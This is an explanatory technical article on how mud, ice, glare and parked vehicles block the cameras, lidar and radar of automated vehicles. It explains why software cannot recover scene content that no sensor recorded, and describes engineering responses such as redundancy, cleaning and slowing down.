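# Blocked Cameras and Lidar in Automated Vehicles: The Limit on What Software Can Recover, and the Engineering Responses

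## How automated vehicles sense the road, and what can block them

In an automated vehicle, a computer does some or all of the driving, using data from sensors on the vehicle. The main sensors are cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar (which does so with radio waves). Robotaxis, driverless trucks and ordinary cars with driver-assistance features all use some mix of them. Mud, ice, a badly strapped load or a parked van can block a sensor's view of the road, leaving part of the scene out of the vehicle's data. Engineers try to detect such blockages, add sensors with a different view, mount sensors in better places, clean them, and make the vehicle slow down or stop when these measures fail.

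### Driver assistance and driverless operation

A blocked sensor matters more in a driverless vehicle than in one with a driver-assistance system. An assistance system steers, brakes or keeps its distance while a driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. If mud covers a camera, the driver can still see through the windscreen. A driverless system has to do all of the driving and handle its own failures. On the scale of the engineering body SAE, most assistance systems are level 2 and robotaxis are level 4.

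Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs robotaxis in several US cities. Its *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), a manual for police and fire crews, states that a driverless vehicle must detect changes in itself or its surroundings, work out a response, and be able to stop safely without human help. Waymo lists a second computer, steering motor and braking system, as well as independent power supplies. These backups guard against broken parts but do not restore a camera's view when its lens is dirty.

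Each system also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, describes a domain that covers all road types, speed limits and hours of the day, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the roadway. A vehicle that meets conditions outside its domain is designed to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Other domains have been far narrower. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) reports that Mcity, a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan, shut down whenever rain or snow kept its wipers running continuously.

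### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi at dusk. Light from a streetlamp bounces off the pedestrian's coat, passes through a camera lens and lands on an imager, a chip that turns light into pixel values. At nearly the same moment, a laser pulse from the lidar and a radio wave from the radar hit the coat and return. So far the vehicle has only measurements of brightness, travel time and frequency.

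The next step is detection, in which software, now mostly neural networks, picks out the patch of image or cluster of laser points that belongs to an object and assigns it a class such as "pedestrian" or "car". In camera images, the software usually marks the object with a rectangular box. The vehicle also has to work out its own position, which is called localization. Waymo's vehicles do this by matching live sensor data to a detailed stored map. At some point in these steps, the software also combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, a process called sensor fusion.

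A single detection gives the pedestrian's position but not their direction of travel. Tracking links successive detections to get a heading and a speed, which the software uses to predict where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning then produces a path and a speed that keep the car clear of those predicted positions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer of software in the company's vehicles that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Finally, control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the car slows.

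According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), all of this happens on board within milliseconds. The process then repeats with new data. Each stage works on the output of the one before, so if something hides the pedestrian from every sensor, the software can't detect or track them, and the planner receives no information about them. The stored map helps with lanes and kerbs, which are fixed, but it doesn't include pedestrians.

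### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera is a passive sensor that records light cast on the scene by the sun, streetlamps or headlights. The lens directs light from each direction to its own spot on the imager, which registers brightness and colour there. Automated vehicles therefore use cameras to read signs and tell red lights from green ones. A single camera can't measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from size, perspective and motion. Anything opaque to visible light can block a camera, and because the lens is small, even a small obstruction can be enough. Zhang and colleagues note that a single drop of water on the lens can disable a camera. Strong light can do the same by overwhelming the imager. In one simulation study that Zhang and colleagues cite, either fog or darkness could raise the rate of missed objects by up to 40%.

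Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in complete darkness. It fires short pulses of near-infrared laser and times the echoes. The distance to an object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. The echo from a pedestrian 40 metres away arrives after about 0.27 microseconds. Millions of pulses in all directions build up a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points that gives shape and position precisely. Mud, cardboard and brick block lidar just as they block a camera, while fog and falling snow scatter the pulses. Zhang and colleagues describe fog-chamber tests in which lidar detected a human figure from 47 metres away in light fog but only from 13 metres in dense fog, with very few points to recognise a person by.

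Radar also uses echoes, but of radio waves, often at 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about 4 millimetres. One common design changes the transmitted frequency at a steady, known rate. When an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a different frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies is proportional to the travel time, and therefore to distance. An object's motion towards or away from the radar also shifts the echo's frequency, so radar measures that speed directly, whereas a camera needs several frames. Fog droplets and dust grains are much smaller than the wavelength, so they barely disturb the waves.

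Rain weakens the radar signal more, though much less than it weakens lidar. According to the survey, heavy rain reduces the signal by about 10 decibels per kilometre for a 77-gigahertz radar, against about 35 for a common type of lidar in similarly poor visibility. For an object 100 metres away, a round trip of 200 metres, that leaves the radar with roughly 63% of its clear-air signal and the lidar with 20%. But radar is poor at telling shapes and sizes apart, and engineers have long criticised it for missing pedestrians. Metal also reflects radio waves, so the body of a truck can hide whatever is behind it. Water absorbs them, which is why wet snow weakens radar more than dry snow does.

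Zhang and colleagues rate how badly different conditions affect each sensor, on a scale from 0 (negligible effect) to 5 (false detections or no detection). A rating of 3 means the sensor makes errors up to 30% of the time.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain (over 25 mm per hour) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fog (visibility under 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Snow | 2–3 | 5 | 2 |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 |
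| Dirt on the sensor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The ratings date from 2021 and lump together many models, some much better than others, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. They are more useful for showing that fog and strong light barely affect radar, while dirt on the sensor affects all three sensor types.

### What a set of sensors covers

A sensor's field of view is the range of directions from which it can receive a signal. Detection range is the distance at which the sensing system reliably detects a road user under current conditions, so fog shortens it without changing the field of view. A blind zone is any space around the vehicle that none of its working sensors can observe. A vehicle can have a blind zone by design, for instance close to a bumper, or develop one on the road when something covers a sensor.

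Designers keep blind zones small by giving a vehicle many sensors with overlapping fields of view. Waymo's sixth-generation system, for example, as announced in August 2024, had 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, plus microphones that pick up sirens. Waymo said the sensors' fields of view overlap all around the vehicle and reach up to 500 metres. That is a best-case range, and the vehicle would detect a pedestrian in fog only at a shorter distance.

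The system's first vehicle is the Ojai, an electric van built by the carmaker Zeekr. The system began driverless operation in February 2026, at first carrying employees and their guests. Public riders followed in the spring, and by 19 August the van was open to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). The sensor counts have not changed since the announcement. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, reported the same three numbers in February 2026, and Waymo again gave the number of cameras as 13 in August.

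The new sensor set is much smaller than that of the older Jaguar robotaxis, which carry 29 cameras and five lidars. Waymo says it needs fewer cameras because each now has a 17-megapixel imager, compared with 5 or 8 megapixels for the alternatives. But with 13 cameras covering the surroundings that 29 used to cover, a single dirty lens probably blocks more of the view. Waymo says lidar and radar fill in where a camera's view is limited.

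How well the sensors can fill in for one another depends on what is missing, because the three kinds supply different information. For the pedestrian at the kerb, lidar gives the position and outline, the cameras show that the outline is a person and that the traffic light is green, and radar gives the speed. Waymo's computer combines the data from all three. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Fortune (2025) contrasted the two approaches when it reported a Waymo vice president's view that lidar and radar add a safety net. Waymo has since argued that its more than 200 million driverless miles settle the matter. Those miles show that a mixed set of sensors can work at scale, but not how a camera-only fleet would have done on the same roads.

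### Three ways of losing sight

Occlusion occurs when something opaque blocks a sensor's view of part of the scene. A wet leaf stuck over a camera can cause it, as can a parked van that hides a child about to cross. Sharpening or brightening the image can't reveal what is hidden, because no light from the hidden area reached the camera. Someone or something must remove the obstruction, or another sensor must observe the same space from a different position. Otherwise, the vehicle must drive as though the hidden space might be occupied.

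Soiling, the general name for dirt, water, ice or insects on a lens or window, is often partly transparent, so a weakened signal still gets through. In tests that Zhang and colleagues cite, an almost even layer of dust on a laser scanner cut its maximum range by 75%. A lidar in that state can still detect the car in front but miss one far down the road. Washing or wiping restores the view. Until then, software still has some data to work with, though less than usual.

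Reduced visibility is a weakening of a sensor's signal by glare, fog, dust, rain or spray. It can occur even when the lens is clean and the road ahead is clear, as when a low sun shines straight into a camera. Wiping the lens doesn't help then, but a different kind of sensor may. Radar works through fog, and Waymo (2020) said its previous generation of lidar could detect objects while the car drove into bright sun. Driving more slowly also helps, because a slower car can stop within a shorter detection range. According to Waymo's California filing, its system tends to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier.

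A partial blockage can become a complete one during a trip. Snowflakes that land on a camera window melt into slush, which blurs the image but still lets some light through. Zhang and colleagues warn that in low temperatures the slush can quickly refreeze into an opaque block. The software then has no image in that direction, and a wiper may not remove the ice. The cleaning system described in Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) also includes heating elements.

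## Why software cannot recover what no sensor recorded

Sharpening or brightening an image can't show what an opaque blockage hid from the camera. More advanced software can fill the gap with a convincing picture of a street, or use earlier frames and a stored map. Whether either method recovers the hidden part of the scene depends on where its information comes from.

### Two streets, one recording

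The output of driving software depends only on the recordings from the vehicle's sensors and on what the software has stored, such as a map, earlier frames and the patterns a neural network learned in training. (Some programs also draw random numbers, but those are unrelated to the street.) A region hidden from every sensor adds nothing to the recordings, so if two scenes differ only inside that region, the software produces the same output for both.

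Suppose two identical cars drive at the same speed along two residential streets that are identical except that a child is standing in one of them. Both cars have the same software, the same stored data and the same patch of mud on the front camera. The mud covers 3 degrees of the view, which is a strip about 2 metres wide at a distance of 40 metres. The child is standing in that strip, and no other sensor covers it. Because the mud blocks the light from the child, every pixel has the same value on both streets. The software therefore produces the same output on both, and whether it reports a clear road or a child, it is wrong on one of them.

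A larger neural network might give a different answer, but it would still give one answer for both streets.

The argument covers only what leaves no trace anywhere in the data. A child behind the mud patch might cast a shadow beyond it or be reflected in a shop window. The recordings with and without the child would then differ, and good software could in principle detect the difference. The same limit applies to a human driver looking through the mud, but the driver can lean to one side and look past it, which amounts to taking a new measurement from a new position.

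### How wrong the answer has to be

Mathematicians call the task of working back from a measurement to the thing measured an inverse problem. Reconstructing a medical scan is one example, and *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) describes the parts of an object that do not affect the measurement as "invisible" to the imaging system. These parts are called the null space, or kernel. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) uses the kernel to explain why neural networks add false details to scans and remove real ones. If two images differ only by something in the kernel, they produce the same measurement, so a method that reconstructs one of them correctly must get the other wrong.

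*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier theorem that any method's worst-case error is at least half the distance between the two most different scenes that could have produced a given recording. For example, software might have to estimate the distance to the nearest object in the hidden strip when the recording fits an object at 10 metres as well as one at 50. An estimate of 30 metres is wrong by 20 metres in both cases, and any other estimate is wrong by more than 20 metres in one of them.

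Iagaru and colleagues also prove that any method whose output looks realistic, agrees with the recording and stays within a narrow range will insert a false detail for at least one scene. This applies to every kind of method, including diffusion models, which many image generators use. A method can avoid the problem by giving a wide range of answers, which in practice means reporting that the contents of the strip are unknown.

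Engineers can reduce the error only by measuring something else, lowering the noise or narrowing the range of scenes that can occur. A fence around a shuttle's track narrows that range by keeping most pedestrians out, whereas on a public street a child could be in almost any gap.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a more general version of the same limit. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much, on average, knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Its usual unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If knowing Y doesn't help in guessing X, their mutual information is zero.

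Let X be the scene, Y the recording and Z the software's output. The scene can affect the output only through the recording, so the three form a chain, X → Y → Z. The data processing inequality states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Once Y is known, Z adds nothing about the scene X, so Y and Z together hold I(X;Y) bits about it. That total also equals I(X;Z) plus whatever Y adds once Z is known. Since that added amount can't be negative, I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y). The same limit applies to a trained network, because its weights were fixed before the trip and can't depend on whether a child is standing there today.

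The same limit applies to decisions. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) concluded that preprocessing an image does not help an optimal classifier, meaning one that makes the best possible use of its input. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove for two classes, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", that the optimal classifier makes at least as many errors on processed images as on the originals.

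Suppose that a pedestrian is in the hidden strip on 2% of trips, and that nothing else in the data bears on whether one is there now. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a pedestrian given the recording is

P(pedestrian | Y) = 0.02 × P(Y | pedestrian) / [0.02 × P(Y | pedestrian) + 0.98 × P(Y | empty)].

The recording is equally likely whether or not a pedestrian is there, so P(Y | pedestrian) and P(Y | empty) cancel, and the estimate stays at 2%. A clear view would have shown which was true, providing about 0.14 bits of information on average. This is much less than one bit because the answer is nearly always "empty". The blocked view provides zero bits, and so does any picture that software computes from it.

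In 1,000 such trips, about 20 have a pedestrian in the strip. Software that always reports "empty" is right 980 times, for an accuracy of 98%, but misses all 20 pedestrians. Reporting "pedestrian" on a random half of the trips would catch about 10 of them but also raise about 490 false alarms. Without information about the strip, the share of pedestrians the software catches equals the share of empty strips it wrongly flags. A high accuracy score is therefore no evidence that a system can cope with a blocked view.

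### Memory and maps

The car may have recorded the strip just before the mud landed. That recording is a real measurement, and Y in the inequality includes it, but it goes out of date quickly. At 50 km/h a car covers about 28 metres in two seconds, so a place that was 40 metres ahead is now only 12 metres ahead, too close for most cars to stop. In the same two seconds an adult walking briskly covers about 3 metres, enough to enter the strip from outside it. An earlier recording is much more useful for a wall or a parked car.

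The car's own movement sometimes reveals what a patch of mud hides. Objects at the side of the road drift outwards across the image as the car approaches, so they may be visible before or after they pass behind the mud. An object straight ahead stays in nearly the same place in the image, and so does a pedestrian on a collision course with the car if both move at a steady speed. Mud in that direction can hide the pedestrian almost until the collision. The strip hidden by the mud narrows as the car approaches, but at 12 metres it's still about 60 centimetres wide, enough to hide a child.

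A stored map also holds measurements, usually from an earlier drive. It can give the position of a kerb or traffic light hidden by the mud, if the object has not moved since. It might also show that the strip contains a school crossing, which would justify raising the estimate above 2%. The higher estimate would be a better guess about the place in general, but it would be the same whether or not a child were on the crossing today.

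### A ball rolls out

Context can be more useful than a map because it comes from the current recording. If a ball rolls out from behind the mud patch in only one of the two streets, the streets differ outside the hidden strip, so the software can give different answers for them.

As a hypothetical example, if a ball appears in 30% of cases with a hidden pedestrian and in 0.5% of cases without one, seeing the ball raises the probability of a pedestrian from 2% to about 55%. Seeing no ball lowers it only to 1.4%. Software should therefore react strongly to a ball, but it can't treat the absence of one as a sign that the strip is empty, because most children cross the road without a ball. Even when the camera records a ball, the software is only inferring the presence of a child from how often balls and children appear together.

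### Filling in the gap

Image restoration cannot recover what dirt on a camera hid, even when the result looks good. Inpainting software fills a hole in an image with content that suits the surroundings. In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) at the car-parts supplier Valeo trained one network to add dirt to clean camera images and another to remove it. They report that removing dirt was much harder because the network had to learn to paint in structures that fit the original image seamlessly. Empty tarmac fits a road, so such a network would paint the same tarmac over a patch of mud whether or not a child was behind it.

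Researchers call such invented content a hallucination. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines it as meaningful image content that comes from the reconstruction procedure and that the measurement doesn't justify as faithful to the true scene. Some hallucinations contradict the measurement, so software can catch them by comparing the reconstructed image with it. *HalluGen* (2025) also describes hallucinations that are consistent with the measurement but still wrong. Tarmac painted over a hidden child is an example, since the sensor recorded only mud there, and that is consistent with any scene behind it.

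Making a restored image more realistic can make it less reliable. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) compared inpainting methods and found that the more realistic ones hallucinated more. They also proved that a perfectly realistic restoration has at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. They use that inherent uncertainty to measure the information "irrevocably lost" during observation.

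In the 2% example, generated streets must have a pedestrian in the strip 2% of the time to look like real ones. But the software can't tell which trips those pedestrians belong on. It misses a real pedestrian on 1.96% of trips and adds a false one on another 1.96%. Its total error rate is therefore 3.9%, about twice the 2% error rate of always answering "empty".

Medical imaging shows that a better-looking picture can mislead. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of brain scans in which a neural network reconstructed images from a faster scan. Image quality matched or exceeded that of the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences, yet 84.8% contained new artefacts. In two patients, the artefacts could have been mistaken for signs of disease, which other scans ruled out. In a car, the danger is that the planning software treats tarmac generated by software as tarmac the camera recorded, whereas a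 brown patch left in the image would at least not give a false picture of what is behind it.

### When some light gets through

Restoration is more plausible when the dirt is partly transparent. Uřičář and colleagues call soiling opaque when no one can tell what a clean lens would have shown, and transparent when the image is blurred or distorted but colours from the scene still come through. Of the 23,853 soiled images in their training set, 81% contained some opaque soiling. They deliberately collected images from dirty lenses, so that figure doesn't show how often opaque dirt occurs on ordinary drives.

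When a film of water covers a lens, the pixel values still depend on the scene, so restoration software has a real measurement to work from. The survey *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) describes a study that used a stereo camera and dripping water to imitate raindrops on a lens. Uřičář and colleagues add that this set-up also recorded the same view without drops, so researchers can check the restored image against a clear one. But they doubt that slow dripping reproduces real rain, which hits the lens hard and splashes.

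A network can also remove something the sensor did record. Gottschling and colleagues tested a network that had learned to reconstruct images made up of ellipses. When they added a logo and a drawing of a bird, which were unlike anything in its training data, the network erased them. A restoration network trained on ordinary traffic could do the same to a faint but real trace of an unusual road user, such as someone pushing a wheelchair loaded with bags.

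The boundary between transparent and opaque is gradual. Iagaru and colleagues show that if a method's output agrees with the recording, any false detail it inserts would change the measurement by at most twice the noise level. Through a thin film, a pedestrian changes the pixel values by far more than that. As the film gets thicker, the change shrinks until it is lost in the noise, and the software can only guess whether the pedestrian is there.

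### Why processing can still help a detector

Engineers clean up images before passing them to a detector, even though processing can't add information, because real detectors are not optimal. They learn from a limited number of examples and often fail to use information that is in the data.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the difference with an encrypted text. The encrypted and plain versions hold the same amount of information under Claude Shannon's information theory, but a person can use only the plain one. Decrypting the text increases what the paper calls usable information. Similarly, brightening a dark image can help a network find a pedestrian whose outline was already in the pixel values.

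Turgeman and Tirer show that such gains are possible even for a strong classifier. In their mathematical model, each example is a long list of numbers from one of two classes, and the classifier picks the class whose average is closer. The classifier would become optimal with unlimited training data. They construct a processing step that lowers its error rate for any finite number of training examples divided equally between the classes. The step discards some of the variation in the numbers but keeps the part that separates the classes. In one simulation with 10,000 training examples, shortening each list from 2,000 numbers to 1,000 cut errors by about 6%.

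Experiments with real pictures showed a similar pattern. Removing noise from small photographs before classifying them reduced errors, and the benefit first grew and then shrank as the number of training examples increased. The noise-removal network had learned from 15,000 clean images, so it added information about what pictures usually look like. That information helps to reveal a pedestrian in a noisy image because the image still contains some signal from the pedestrian, which it would not if opaque mud had blocked the sensor's view.

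### What photon counts can and cannot do

Tesla's camera system is a harder case, because Tesla says that a change in processing lets its cars drive towards the sun. In April 2025 an analyst asked how a car with only cameras would deal with glare, fog and dust. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that glare "does not blind the camera", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said that ordinary processing washes out the picture and adds noise, and that Tesla bypasses it with a method called "direct photon count".

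Tesla says it bypasses the image signal processor, which turns a camera's raw data into a picture for people to look at. The processor removes noise, adjusts colours and brightness, and compresses the result. Raw pixel values are proportional to the light that fell on the sensor, and they come in finer steps. A 12-bit raw value has 4,096 possible levels, compared with 256 for an 8-bit value in an ordinary picture. *Dark-ISP* (2025), a paper on object detection in low light, reports that the conversion loses substantial information.

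The data processing inequality supports Tesla on this point. The ordinary picture comes from the raw data, so it can't hold more information about the street and often holds less. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a bright scene. The green pixels were close to saturation, the point at which a pixel can register no more light, while the red ones still showed the edges of objects clearly. Software with access to the raw red values can use those edges.

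Whether a detector benefits depends on its design. Wang and colleagues tested two detectors on real photographs taken in daylight, low light, rain and fog. They scored each detector by mean average precision (mAP), which rises as the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Detector | Ordinary images | Raw data, standard detector | Raw data, ILLRAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 18.4 | 18.1 | 23.3 |
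| Deformable DETR | 16.6 | 20.5 | 22.3 |

Switching to raw data made Cascade R-CNN slightly worse and Deformable DETR clearly better. Both improved when Wang and colleagues added ILLRAW, an input stage they designed for raw data. In fog, ILLRAW raised the Cascade R-CNN score from 14.4 to 18.4, still below the 21.0 the same detector reached with ordinary images in normal conditions. So raw data can help considerably in poor visibility without making up for all of the loss.

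Saturation sets a firmer limit. A pixel collects electric charge as light falls on it, and once it's full it gives the same maximum value however much more light arrives. If glare from a low sun fills all the pixels in which a child would appear, their raw values are the same with and without the child. As in the two-streets argument, software can't tell the two scenes apart from those pixels. A shorter exposure may keep the pixels from filling up, but it is a new measurement that the camera has to make at the time. Mud is a simpler case, because a covered pixel accurately records the light coming from the back of the mud.

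Musk also said that the cars can see in fog "as well as people can, probably better". Raw data may preserve faint contrasts that compression would remove, so some benefit is plausible. But fog can weaken the contrast between a pedestrian and the background until it is smaller than the noise in the raw values, and then bypassing the image processor doesn't help.

It is hard for anyone outside Tesla to judge how much the method helps on the road. In May 2026 Musk posted an ordinary image beside a "photon count reconstruction". The website KOCPC reported that the outlines of houses, trees and vehicles are clear in the reconstruction, but one pair of pictures chosen by the manufacturer is weak evidence. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to keep a presentation about the method confidential. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway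 Visibility Conditions* (2026), a March report from its investigation of Tesla crashes, states that the agency didn't know when Tesla had introduced the method or in which vehicles. In July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for those details, for test results and for how much the method reduces glare.

### Driving with an unknown ahead

The limit is on what a vehicle can know, and the vehicle may still be able to drive safely within it. In the 2% example, the software couldn't determine whether a pedestrian was in the strip, but its estimate was correct and useful. A 2% chance of hitting someone is far too high to continue at full speed, so a planner that receives "unknown, perhaps 2%" has a reason to brake that it would lack if it received "empty". Another sensor with a clear view of the strip could then supply a new measurement to show whether anyone is there.

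An off-road vehicle can also get a new measurement by turning. The Automotive Research Center's *Adaptive Trajectory Planning in Response to Partial Loss of Sensor Data* describes a joint project of Mississippi State University and the University of Michigan, completed in 2024. The software tries to fill in small gaps in camera images, but it treats space behind dirt on the lidar as unknown. In one demonstration, the vehicle had to get through openings in two walls with part of its lidar blocked. It steered to sweep the working part of the lidar across the unknown space, and found the first opening. As it turned towards that opening, it relied on a map built from its earlier measurements, and it found the second opening on the way through.

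The project reports clear improvements in navigation, both in simulation and on real vehicles. But the walls in the demonstration did not move, so the stored map stayed correct while the lidar pointed elsewhere. On a street, the vehicle would also have to drive slowly enough to stop for someone who walked into the mapped space after the lidar had turned away.

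## Obstructions on the vehicle and obstructions in the road scene

Mud on a lens or a van parked at the kerb can hide a child from a vehicle's camera, and in either case software cannot recover the child from the recording. Driving a few metres further usually reveals what is behind the van, but the mud moves with the car and keeps blocking the same part of the camera's view.

On-vehicle occlusion is caused by something attached to or resting on the vehicle, such as mud, ice, cargo, a trailer or the vehicle's own bodywork. Scene occlusion is caused by something in the road environment, such as a parked van, a wall or another vehicle. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the obstruction would come along if the vehicle drove away, as a roof box would.

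| | On-vehicle occlusion | Scene occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Does driving on uncover the hidden area? | Only partly, because the same directions stay hidden | Usually, as the vehicle passes the obstruction |
| How long does the loss last? | Until someone or something removes the obstruction | Usually seconds |
| How much of the view does it take? | Often a large part of one sensor's view | Usually a narrow part, which grows as the vehicle approaches |
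| Do several sensors lose the same area? | Often not, unless snow or mud covers them all | Usually, at least in part |
| How easily does the system notice? | Often with difficulty, because mud may leave only a blur or a lack of echoes | Usually easily, because the sensors record the obstruction as an object |
| Who can remove it? | A cleaning system, the driver or a technician | Usually nobody in the vehicle, which has to wait or drive round |

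### How much of the view an object takes

An object of width w, centred in front of a sensor at distance d, covers an angle of

2·arctan(w/2d).

Suppose a clod of mud 20 mm wide sits 10 mm from a small lens. Then w/2d is 1, and the clod covers 90 degrees, or three-quarters of a 120-degree field of view. A van 2 metres wide, seen from behind at 10 metres, covers only about 11 degrees because, although it is a hundred times wider than the clod, it is a thousand times further away. The hidden area widens with distance in both cases. At 40 metres from the camera, the van hides a strip 8 metres wide and the clod hides one 80 metres wide.

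Close to the lens, a few centimetres make a large difference to how much an obstruction blocks. Many driver-assistance cameras sit behind the windscreen, and if the glass is 60 mm from the lens, the same clod on it covers only 19 degrees of the view.

### Why a speck dims the image

The formula treats the sensor as a single point. That works well for a van but less well for dirt 10 mm away, because light enters a camera through an opening several millimetres wide. Each point in the scene sends light across the whole opening, and the lens focuses that light onto one spot on the imager. A speck smaller than the opening can't block all the light from any one point. A round speck 1 mm wide in front of a 4 mm opening blocks at most a sixteenth of the opening's area, so the affected part of the image loses at most about 6% of its light and keeps its detail.

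An object wider than the opening can block some points completely. If the opening has width a, complete blockage covers an angle of 2·arctan((w − a)/2d). With a 4 mm opening, the 20 mm clod completely blocks about 77 degrees. A blurred border, where some light still gets through, widens the affected area to about 100 degrees. The van's blurred border is far too narrow to notice, so its edges look sharp.

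Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, describe the effect of dirt with one equation:

I = I₀·(α ∗ k) + I_α ∗ k.

Here I is the recorded image and I₀ is the image a clean lens would have given. α is the fraction of light that gets through each part of the dirt, k is the blur that arises because the dirt is out of focus, and ∗ means applying that blur. The last term is light that the dirt itself adds, for instance by scattering sunlight towards the imager. Software given the dirt pattern can subtract the added light and correct for the dimming wherever α ∗ k is above zero, because the image still contains the scene there. Where α ∗ k is zero, no light from the scene is recorded, and software has to rely on neighbouring pixels.

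Gu and colleagues measured the dirt pattern by projecting shifting checkerboards onto a scene and photographing them through a dirty lens. The black squares sent out no light, so any brightness there came from the dirt. In a simulation with a dirt pattern from these photographs, their method recovered the original image with an average error of 0.44%. They can also estimate the pattern from a collection of ordinary photographs taken through the same dirt. On a wet road, though, the next splash would make either estimate out of date.

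Li and Cao (2025), in *Seeing through Unclear Glass*, studied dirty glass 3 to 12 cm from the lens, a setup similar to a camera behind a windscreen. Thick dirt, such as muddy water or leaf fragments, blocked the view completely at its core and blurred it around the border. Li and Cao treat the border as a deblurring task and the core as an inpainting task. Their network can use light from the scene to restore the border, but it has to invent the core. They took their training photographs from a tripod with nothing moving in the background, so the results are limited evidence of whether the network would restore a pedestrian walking past the edge of a mud patch.

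### What a covered lidar window does to the point cloud

A spinning lidar sends the pulses for each direction through a different small part of its window. A patch of opaque mud therefore removes every point in the directions it covers, at any distance, leaving an empty wedge in the point cloud. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) simulates a temporary blockage by deleting all points within a chosen range of horizontal angles.

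A parked van hides only the area behind it, whereas mud on the lidar hides an area that begins at the sensor. With the van, the lidar still records the road in front of it and its rear doors, so the vehicle can measure where the hidden area begins. Planning software can use that measurement to slow the vehicle before a child could step out.

A thin film of dirt weakens each lidar pulse twice, on the way out and on the way back. If it lets half the light through each time, a quarter of the echo remains. The echo from a surface large enough to fill the laser beam weakens with the square of the surface's distance, so cutting the signal to a quarter roughly halves the maximum range.

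Thick mud can block a lidar almost completely. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* describes off-road trials in Nevada in which a test car drove through numerous muddy puddles. After one day, its front lidar's visibility was nearly zero. The researchers then spread mud on the lidar's cover to match its condition after the drive, and pointed the lidar at a board 1.5 metres square. The mud reduced the number of points on the board by up to 99.9%. This was a deliberate test of complete blockage, so it doesn't show how quickly a lidar gets dirty on paved roads.

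Damage to the cover can have nearly as large an effect. For the NHTSA report *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) sandblasted a lidar cover to imitate heavy pitting and scratching. The number of points on a car 13 metres ahead fell from 2,050 to 62. They also tested a different lidar at about the same distance, using silicone sealant to imitate tree sap, and the number fell from 666 to 425. Sealant bends much of the light instead of stopping it, and Stowe and colleagues found that it could sometimes act as a lens and strengthen the returning signal.

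A vehicle can't rely on missing points alone to recognise a blockage such as mud on its lidar, because open sky returns no echo and a dark surface may return very little. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* shows a white car with a normal set of points beside a black car with almost none. The Nevada researchers, however, using a different lidar, found nearly the same number of points on a black car as on a white one at distances up to 100 metres. A gap that stays at the same angle while the vehicle turns is better evidence of a blockage, since a gap caused by a black car would shift.

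### What driving on reveals

At 30 km/h, a car covers the 10 metres to a parked van in 1.2 seconds, and its sensors can then record what was behind the van. Mud on a sensor blocks the same directions throughout the drive, but the scenery in those directions changes as the car moves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this movement in *Let's See Clearly* to clean up video from a moving camera with a dirty lens. Their software estimates how the picture shifts between frames and fills the dirty areas with clean pixels from neighbouring frames.

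If the software uses later frames, the car has to wait for them, and no frame helps with a pedestrian on a collision course who stays behind the mud in all of them. The network in *Let's See Clearly* was trained on synthetic dirt, which may not match what builds up on a car in winter.

Movement doesn't always clear a scene occlusion, because the obstruction may be moving too. A truck 2.5 metres wide and 20 metres ahead covers about 7 degrees of the car's view. As long as the car follows at the same speed, the truck hides whatever is in front of it as persistently as mud on the sensor would. But the car can drop back to 40 metres, which halves the angle, or change lanes, and neither manoeuvre would help with mud.

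The two kinds also differ in how much a second sensor helps. Suppose a car has two cameras 1.5 metres apart at the front, with the van 10 metres ahead and centred between them. At a distance of 40 metres, the van hides a strip 8 metres wide from each camera. The strips overlap by 3.5 metres, so an area wide enough to hold a child is hidden from both. If a clod of mud covers one camera, the other still has its full view. But snow or freezing spray can cover both, leaving the car with no view in that direction.

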